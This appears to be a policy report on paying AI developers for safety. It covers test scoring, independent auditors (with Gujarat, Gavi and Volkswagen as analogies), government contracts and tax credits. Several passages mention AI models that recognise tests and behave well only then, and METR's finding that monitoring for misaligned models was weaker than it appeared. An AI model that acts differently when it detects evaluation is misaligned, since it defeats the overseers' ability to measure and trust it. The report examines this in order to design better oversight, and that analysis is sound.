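An evaluator can do the equivalent of paying a premium by giving more weight to difficult test cases. Suppose a test has 900 simple attacks, of which a model resists 95%, and 100 sophisticated ones, of which it resists 40%. Fixing 20 failures of either kind raises the overall score by two points, so the developer will fix whichever are cheaper. If a sophisticated attack costs three times as much to fix, giving it triple weight removes the incentive to favor simple ones. But the attacks that are hardest to fix aren't necessarily the most harmful. Ordinary users are more likely to try the simple attacks, so the extra weight might draw engineers away from the failures that matter most. The evaluator would also have to revise the weights often, as difficult cases become easier.

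Scoring harmless refusals as failures discourages developers from raising their refusal rate by refusing almost everything. In the earlier example, a more cautious chatbot gave 9 fewer dangerous answers about chemicals but refused 1,000 more harmless questions. If a chatbot loses one point for a harmless refusal and w points for a dangerous answer, the change raises its score only if 9w is greater than 1,000, so w has to be above 111. The funder has to choose w, and a low value would reward a chatbot that answers everything. For nerve agents, 111 is probably far too low. Penalizing harmless refusals is the easiest of these rules to adopt because the evaluator needs only a set of harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones.

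Risk adjustment is more useful for incident counts than for test scores, because developers can all take the same test but have different customers. Suppose unsupervised agents usually cause 4 incidents per million tasks and ordinary chat causes 0.1 per million. Company A handles 10 million agent tasks and 90 million chats, so it would be expected to have 40 + 9 = 49 incidents. Company B handles 100 million chats and would be expected to have 10. If A has 45 incidents and B has 12, A has done better than expected and B worse, even though B has far fewer incidents. Without the adjustment, A could improve its record just by withdrawing its agents.

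However, an AI company chooses whether to release an agent that it can't control, whereas a hospital doesn't choose how poor its district is. Adjusting for the company's choice would excuse the risk a government wants to discourage, so adjustment makes sense only for uses that the government wants someone to serve. The usual incident rates would also come from very few companies. With five developers of similar size, each would supply about a fifth of the data behind its own standard, and sorting them into groups of similar companies, as Medicare does with hospitals, would leave hardly any to compare within each group.

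Rolling averages transfer badly to AI too. A college is much the same institution after three years, but a three-year average for an AI developer would mostly describe models it no longer sells. Averaging repeated tests of the current model would reduce the role of luck without including old models. A government could easily copy the use of several measures, but a simple average would let a developer offset a weakness in one area with strength in another. A model that scores 99% on three tests and 63% on resisting requests for help with biological weapons averages 90%, the same as one that scores 90% on all four. A government could require a minimum score in the most dangerous categories, but that would bring back the pass mark and the incentive to do just enough to reach it.

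## Who measures, and which audit rules kept measurements honest

Premiums, risk adjustment and minimum scores all depend on accurate measurements. But OSHA's worksites reported their own injuries, and hospitals write the records that Medicare uses to judge them. The usual remedy is an outside auditor, though the company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment with factories in India is the best available test of whether a different arrangement makes audits more honest.

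### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably reported some measurements they hadn't taken.

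Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

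1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

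Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, which showed how honest the ordinary auditors were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The table covers all the pollutants.

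| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from a better choice of firms.

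#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings.

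The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's records suggest that honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit.

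#### Which rules mattered

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee without measuring properly. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And random assignment would do little good if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

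They estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' cleanup spending, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge, since the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat made random assignment compulsory across the state in 2015, using software that leaves no discretion to auditors or officials. The state later introduced a market in the city of Surat where factories trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, 344 factories there had monitors that sent live readings of their particle emissions, and researchers randomly assigned half of them to the market. Those factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the rest. Because all 344 had monitors, the market itself probably caused the difference. This is much better evidence for paying by results than anything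 from the colleges. But the monitors directly measure the pollution the state wants to reduce, and no such instrument exists for AI safety.

### Paying for vaccinations that countries reported

In the early 2000s, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Household surveys, which ask families directly, provide a check on those reports.

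*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared government reports with surveys in the 51 countries that had received payments by 2006. The governments reported 13.9 million additional children immunised, while the survey estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million when $150 million was due on the survey estimate, or about $39 for each additional child in that estimate. Six countries overstated their gains fourfold and eight understated them, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008).

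Governments did not necessarily lie, since, as Lim suggested, clinics might have kept poor records or health workers might have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. But the gap between reports and surveys widened when the payments began. A commentary in the same journal called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive", according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) later concluded from African data that governments had misreported to the donor paying them.

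#### Why Gavi's audits missed it

Gavi audited the immunization figures that countries reported. *Auditing the quality of immunization data* (Ronveaux et al., 2005) describes how auditors visited a sample of clinics, recounted the doses in their paper records and divided the result by the number the clinics had reported. A country needed a score of at least 80% to qualify for rewards. The audits caught careless reporting, revealing inconsistent figures in many countries.

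However, a recount can only show whether a report matches the clinic's records, and the records may be wrong. If a clinic vaccinates 600 children, writes down 800 and reports 1,000, the audit divides 800 by 1,000 and passes the clinic at 80%, though it vaccinated only 60% of the children it claimed. Gavi used these audits in the same years that it overpaid by about $140 million. An auditor who checks an AI developer's safety report against the developer's own test logs could likewise miss errors in the logs.

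Gavi froze the payments within days of the study's publication, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* explains that Gavi now requires regular surveys and yearly data reviews from countries that apply for support. But between 2011 and 2015, reports and surveys still differed by more than 10% in 32 of the 73 eligible countries, so the rewards were probably not the only cause of bad data.

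Gavi's support also seems to have done good. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to estimate that it raised coverage with this vaccine by about 8 percentage points. That estimate covers all of Gavi's support, not just the $20 payments, but it shows that a funder can get real results while also paying for many false ones.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on an accurate emissions test. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million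 cars worldwide had the software.

The fraud came to light because outsiders tested cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable analysers attached to their exhausts. In these 2013 tests, both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road, although they passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for repair, but California's regulator retested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

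The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by saying it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, and it declined to tell carmakers what those tests would be. The European Union was already preparing a road test, and required new models to pass one from September 2017. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the road test than from earlier ones, though better technology also became available over those years. The road test covers only a limited range of temperatures and driving styles, so a carmaker can still design for those conditions.

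AI models can detect tests too, even if nobody programmed them to. Unannounced tests and data from real use would help in either case. Randomly assigning auditors and paying them better would not, because even an honest auditor would have passed a Volkswagen after running the standard laboratory test.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluation of the leading AI developers mostly happens when a developer invites or commissions it. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

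Their alternative resembles Gujarat's. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not sell the developer advice on fixing the problems they found.

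Unlike the Gujarat scheme, this plan would have the administrator choose evaluators by rotation or competitive bidding instead of at random. It also has no bonus for accuracy, although good work would help an evaluator win later assignments. An oversight body would review some evaluations at random, plus the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order more tests at the evaluator's expense if the evidence did not support the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping test cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases they are, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts.

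Repeat checks alone would be an expensive way to keep evaluators honest. Suppose a lenient report would win an evaluator $1 million of profit from future business, and someone rechecks 20% of reports and always catches false ones. The penalty would then have to exceed $5 million to deter leniency. A small evaluator could not pay that much, so the threat would be credible only up to the value of its business. Random assignment removes most of the $1 million gain, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

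Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for textile plants. Few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them know the developers' staff socially or used to work with them. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, which would suit AI but would also give evaluators and developers' staff more time to become friendly.

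None of this is in place. The new state laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs) do not create such a common fund, and many of the bodies in the plan do not exist. The White House accord leaves the companies to hire their own auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist. Kalkar and colleagues call the accord a form of self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

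### What evaluators can see and publish

Access matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor could sample water at the outlet pipe. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that depend largely on what the auditor can see. At the lowest level, which matched the industry's best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

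The proposal's near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level. Auditors might need to interview staff and inspect a model's internal workings, its training and the company's allocation of computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some contributors to the proposal belong to evaluation groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from wider access.

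Kalkar and colleagues add a rule for developers that refuse to give evaluators access. A neutral arbitrator would settle these disputes, and an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If a reward required a positive finding, a developer could not earn it by withholding evidence.

#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some outsiders much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

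OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter, because leading developers release a new model about every two months.

The bank comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and took part voluntarily.

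METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise Anthropic. On 20 October 2026, it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

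This is encouraging, since auditors chosen by Gujarat's plants reported only about a third as many readings over the limit as the repeat checks found. METR's reputation probably explains part of the difference. But none of Anthropic's tax credits or government contracts depended on METR's opinion, and the pressure on an evaluator would grow if they did.

In its next report, on 5 November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check it. An agency that pays for safety could avoid this problem by requiring the full report. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing evaluators receive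 the full report and the public receive a shorter statement.

### Which safeguards AI has

| Safeguard | Evidence from elsewhere | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | Missing: developers choose their evaluators |
| Pay from a common fund | Part of the same package | Missing, though Kalkar and colleagues propose it |
| Repeat checks | Part of the same package; California's retests also exposed Volkswagen's failed repair | Partial: METR reviews some of Anthropic's claims, but nobody routinely repeats evaluators' measurements |
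| Secret tests | American regulators adopted them after the Volkswagen case; little direct evidence of their effect | Partial: Gray Swan and some others keep test items private |
| Field data | Household surveys and road tests revealed what official figures had missed | Partial: embedded evaluators see some internal data, and public incident reports are unverified |

Repeat checks are probably the easiest to add. A second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model for far less than it costs to send chemists to a factory, if the developer keeps that version available. Field data would take longer, because developers hold most records of how people use their models, and privacy rules limit what they can share.

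A government that offers a voluntary reward can make random assignment of evaluators, a fixed fee and unannounced retests conditions of applying, without waiting for a law that covers every developer. Developers that dislike the terms can stay out, so the reward has to be worth more to them than control over their evaluator.

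## Government contracts and tax credits tied to safety

Governments can most easily reward AI developers with contracts and tax credits, but both are small next to what the leading developers earn. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI received the full $200 million in one year, it would be 0.4% of its current revenue, about the same share that the median-state college in the earlier example could gain by producing 10% more graduates. Government contracts can also bring prestige and other customers, so this figure somewhat understates their value.

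### What public buyers require

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of a standard clause for AI purchases, let the government test a product at any time with its own benchmarks. The tests would run on the system that officials used, and the government would not have to reveal the questions. These terms address two problems described earlier: developers may submit a safer version than they sell, or train on the test. But the draft set no pass mark and offered no extra payment for a good result.

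The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government kept its right to run automated tests, including safety tests. The government can also suspend a product at any time, whereas the drafts allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, they have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and they show compliance partly through documents such as subcontractor attestations.

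So the clause mostly rewards vendors for their practices and attestations. Measured behaviour matters only if an agency runs the tests and acts on the results, and a vendor with excellent results earns no more than one with barely tolerable results. The GSA also issued the clause as a temporary deviation from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, so vendors can't be sure how long these terms will last. Unstable rules seem to have weakened performance-based funding in many states.

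California has relied on attestation alone. *Executive Order N-5-26*, which the governor signed on 30 March 2026, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. Companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order does not require anyone to check these accounts or test the products. Its list also omits the dangers that most concern proponents of AI safety rewards, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

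The recommendations were due by 28 July. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, mentions the earlier order but no resulting certification, and the state does not seem to have published one. California already had bidders describe their AI products on a form, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). Under the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services SITeS Procurement Process*, departments that rate a use of office software as low-risk keep the assessment themselves and can go ahead with the purchase, which gives a department in a hurry a reason to choose that rating.

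The September order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that independent verification organizations (IVOs) must meet. A state buyer could then set a stronger condition by requiring an IVO's findings instead of the vendor's own account. That condition might also remain in force if Congress overrode general state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) notes that the White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws but would let states keep control of their own AI purchases.

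In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed making eligibility for federal contracts depend mainly on how models perform. Large developers would have to complete a government evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release" before they could win a contract. The requirement would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and perhaps deception and evasion of oversight. Companies that failed would lose their eligibility, Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

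The letter does not define what result would earn a greenlight. A test of dangerous knowledge alone would favour weak models, as the biological weapons benchmark described earlier did. A more useful test would measure how much dangerous help a determined user can get despite the safeguards.

The administration has so far chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White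 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder, but vendors need to know roughly what the standard is to work towards it.

| Scheme | What the vendor must do | What the scheme rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause (in effect) | Report weaker guardrails and violations, document compliance, allow government tests | Mostly practice and attestation |
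| California's Order N-5-26 (certifications pending) | Describe its own policies and safeguards | Attestation |
| ARI's safety review (proposed) | Pass an evaluation before release | Measured behaviour |

### A pass mark and a price preference compared

Suppose an agency wants to buy a chatbot and tests how often attackers can get each vendor's product to give a harmful answer. It could exclude every product that fails more than 3% of the time and then choose the cheapest of the rest. Or it could add $300,000 to each bid for every percentage point of failure, choose the lowest total, and pay the winner its original bid.

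| Vendor | Failure rate | Bid | Meets the 3% pass mark | Bid plus $300,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | $10.4 million | Yes | $10.70 million |
| B | 2.8% | $10.1 million | Yes | $10.94 million |
| C | 3.3% | $9.9 million | No | $10.89 million |
| D | 9.0% | $9.0 million | No | $11.70 million |

With the pass mark, B wins. C has a strong reason to improve, because it would win if it cut its failure rate by 0.3 points. D would have to cut its rate by two-thirds and may not bother for one contract. A gets nothing for being safer than B, and might do better next time by spending less on safety and lowering its price, as long as its failure rate stayed under 3%.

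With the price preference, A wins. B could beat A by cutting its failure rate below 2%, and D could by cutting its rate below about 5.7%, which is far above the pass mark. So the preference gives all four vendors a reason to improve. The incentive is weaker than if the agency paid each vendor for its score, because only one vendor gets the contract and an improvement that doesn't change the winner earns nothing. The preference works best on vendors that bid for many contracts against different rivals, since a lower failure rate would win them a few more contracts.

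The agency pays $1.4 million more for A than it would have paid for D, and it has to decide whether the lower failure rate is worth that. It also needs a long test. If a product's true failure rate is 3%, a 200-item test measures it with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 1.2 percentage points, or about $360,000 in the comparison. That is more than A's lead over either B or C, so luck could easily decide the contract. With 2,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, or $110,000.

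A very low price can also make up for poor safety. If D bid $7.9 million, its total would be $10.6 million and it would win with a failure rate of 9%. An agency could prevent this by combining the preference with a minimum standard for the most dangerous requests.

### When the buyer has other aims

The aim that most commonly competes with safety is a low price. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that in October 2026 federal agencies got 40% off usage of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. In the example, a 40% discount on a $10 million bid would offset more than 13 points of failure. A safety preference has to be fairly large to matter when developers offer such discounts.

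A buyer may also want a model that refuses less. Under the GSA's March draft, an AI system "must not refuse" requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that companies would have to disable their safety guardrails. The draft said that vendors need not retrain their models, so a vendor might have had to remove a separate filter but could have kept a model trained to refuse. Even so, the government would have been testing products for safety while restricting one way to make them safe. Will's account of the final clause leaves open whether this rule survived, but the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies, according to the Wiley alert.

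The government also has a reasonable argument. An agency that studies malware or nerve agents needs answers that a public chatbot should refuse, and officials may not want a company to decide which lawful work they can do. A safety test for such an agency should therefore use requests that suit its work. Judging products by the refusal rate expected of a public chatbot could lead the agency to buy the wrong one.

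Political aims are harder to separate from safety. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) explains in *'Hallelujah'* that the GSA dropped its list of these principles from the final clause, but vendors must still provide documents about them on request. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said this could mean very different things to different people. If an agency combined all its tests into one result, it could mark a model down for its politics and call it unsafe. Publishing a separate result for each test would make this easier to spot.

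In the most serious conflict so far, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, the first time it had applied that label to an American company, according to the law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's product in their military work, but a federal judge soon blocked the designation. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* says the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. California responded in Order N-5-26 by having its own security officer review such designations, so that state agencies could keep buying from a company if the officer found its designation improper.

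Anthropic lost standing with its largest potential customer because of limits it regarded as safeguards. Other vendors could reasonably conclude that federal buyers value compliance more than restraint, and a modest preference for safety would not change that impression. The dispute also suggests that contract money has limited influence, since Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million rather than drop the limits.

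ARI's letter includes two partial safeguards. Reviewers from an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a developer would have to stand aside, and the government would publish its methods and findings, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details. Keeping the testing body separate from the agencies that buy AI would also help. ARI wants to use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements, but CAISI answers to the same president as the buying agencies.

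### The terms of the tax credits

A tax authority does not use the product, so it has less reason to favour a compliant vendor. But it has to decide what counts as safety research, which is hard even for specialists.

The 25% credit that ARI proposed in 2025 would cover eight areas of research, including security and alignment but also data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. It would expire after ten years. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models become more capable. The policy requirement would add little today, because California has required large developers to adopt safety frameworks and report publicly on their risk management since January 2026.

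It is unclear how much a developer would receive. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives the example of a company with $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel describes a quarter of that, $10 million, as income the company would not pay tax on. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, this would save the company $2.1 million, much less than a $10 million credit would. The company must also spend more than it did the previous year, but it is unclear whether the credit would cover all the spending or only the increase. The table assumes that the company spent $30 million the year before.

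| Version of the incentive | Tax saved | Share of the $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million | 25% |
| 25% credit on the $10 million increase | $2.5 million | 6% |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $2.1 million | 5% |

A credit on all spending, paid only if spending rises from the previous year, creates a threshold. A developer that spent $200 million last year would get nothing for spending $199 million this year, but about $50 million for spending $201 million.

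A credit on the increase avoids that jump but has a different weakness. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents of next year's credit if its spending keeps rising. With a yearly discount rate r,

net gain per extra dollar = 0.25 − 0.25 / (1 + r)

At a rate of 10%, this is about 2.3 cents. A nominal 25% credit would then hardly affect how a developer uses its next dollar, which is the decision Arbel hopes to influence. The general research credit that Congress created in 1981 had a similar flaw, because its baseline was the average of the previous three years. Congress replaced this with a more fixed baseline in 1989.

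A fixed baseline would suit AI developers only partly, because they are growing so fast. Suppose a developer's research budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and it keeps spending 2% on safety. Its safety spending rises from $200 million to $400 million, so a credit on the increase pays it $50 million even though its priorities haven't changed. The government could instead pay only for safety spending above a set share of the research budget. This would better address what Arbel thinks is the problem, which is how developers divide their money.

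An ordinary credit is also of little immediate use to a company that owes no tax. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Haykel suggests that the government could pay loss-making companies the credit in cash or let them sell it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's research credit would also reward spending at first, and the clawback would later penalise harm. Their credit for customers that buy certified AI services would probably depend on test results, and it could involve much more money. If a developer sold $25 billion of services a year to eligible businesses, a 2% credit would be worth $500 million a year to those businesses, and the developer could lose some of those sales if it lost its certificate. A developer would need $2 billion of qualifying research to get as much from a 25% research credit. But most of the $500 million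 would probably go to customers that would have bought the same services anyway, and it would subsidise the use of AI in general. The larger sum would also give developers more reason to game the certification.

### Relabelling ordinary work as safety research

If a 25% credit covers safety research spending above last year's, a developer that reclassifies $50 million of ordinary engineering as safety research earns $12.5 million. That is a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue, but the developer's tax department would only have to do some paperwork to get it. This would not necessarily require lying, since work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could pass as alignment research, and work on a better interface could pass as research on human-AI collaboration.

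The moving baseline limits the gain. Next year's baseline would include the $50 million, so the developer would have to relabel another $50 million of work to earn the same amount again.

Ordinary tax penalties might not deter developers much. In the United States, the usual penalty for a careless or unjustified claim is 20% of the unpaid tax. If a developer that wrongly saved $12.5 million in tax had a 20% chance of being caught, its expected cost would be 0.2 × ($12.5 million + $2.5 million) = $3 million, leaving an expected gain of $9.5 million. The penalty would have to be $50 million to remove the gain at that rate of detection. Tax officials examine very large companies more often than others, but they may still struggle to prove that a project was not safety research.

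#### Evidence from research tax breaks

China taxes approved high-technology companies at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, they spend a large enough share of their sales on research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) found that many companies reported research spending just above the required share. Their other administrative costs dropped abruptly at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. The paper estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending, but it also found a real increase in research.

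If 24% of the claims for a 25% credit on safety research were relabelled, the government would pay about 33 cents for each dollar of real research instead of 25. That might be acceptable, but the share could well be higher for AI, because a developer would be passing off one kind of research as another, done by the same engineers on the same chips, whereas the Chinese companies passed off administration as research.

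Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when companies often relabel other spending as research. This is probably because companies far from the threshold gain nothing by relabelling, whereas an ordinary credit pays for every relabelled dollar. The case against thresholds is therefore weaker for research spending than for test scores.

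British evidence is mixed. The tax authority checked a random sample of claims for 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the cost of its research tax reliefs. Most of the error and fraud was in the scheme for small companies, so the leading AI developers might claim more carefully. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) found that British companies that became eligible for more generous relief also produced more patents, which they could not have done just by relabelling other spending as research. AI safety has no sign of real research as convenient as patents. Published papers come closest, but companies also publish papers about their products.

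#### How drug companies used the orphan drug credit

The orphan drug credit, one of Arbel's models, has tighter rules than ARI's proposal. It originally covered 50% of the cost of clinical tests for a rare disease, usually defined as one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Congress cut the rate to 25% in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration must designate a drug as a treatment for a rare disease before the cost of testing it counts, which makes it difficult to claim the credit for unrelated work.

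The economist Wesley Yin found that the Orphan Drug Act led to more clinical trials for rare diseases, but he later found that part of this response was research on rare subtypes of common diseases. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of the roughly 450 drugs with orphan approval were first approved for mass-market use. Some patients surely benefited when companies tested existing drugs on rare conditions, but a company with a bestselling drug needed less help to run those tests.

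An AI developer could divide its projects in the same way. It might present the security testing of a new coding agent as a separate research project, even though no large customer would buy the agent without that testing. The government would be paying for real safety work that the developer would have done anyway, and a tax auditor would find nothing wrong with the accounts.

### Which safeguards each reward could adopt

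Contracts can use most of the safeguards that worked elsewhere. One central body could test each product for all agencies, which would make a 2,000-item test affordable. It could assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee. The tests could count unnecessary refusals as failures, which government buyers seem to want anyway. Reports of weaker guardrails, which the GSA requires within seven days, could trigger new tests.

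Federal agencies also have records of how AI models behave in real use, which most outside evaluators lack. The GSA's March draft would give the government ownership of everything its staff typed into an AI system and everything the system produced, including logs. Agencies could sample these records to check whether products with low failure rates in tests also caused fewer problems at work. This would reveal some models that behave well only when they recognise a test, but it would provide little evidence about dangers that don't arise in office work.

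The most useful changes to tax credits would be to cover fewer kinds of research and to base payment on the share of the research budget that goes to safety. As with orphan drugs, specialists could approve projects before spending on them qualifies for the credit. CAISI could do this, perhaps with help from outside researchers. Approval should depend partly on whether the developer would need the work anyway to sell its product, so that the credit doesn't pay for routine testing. Random checks of claims, like Britain's, would show how much relabelling remained.

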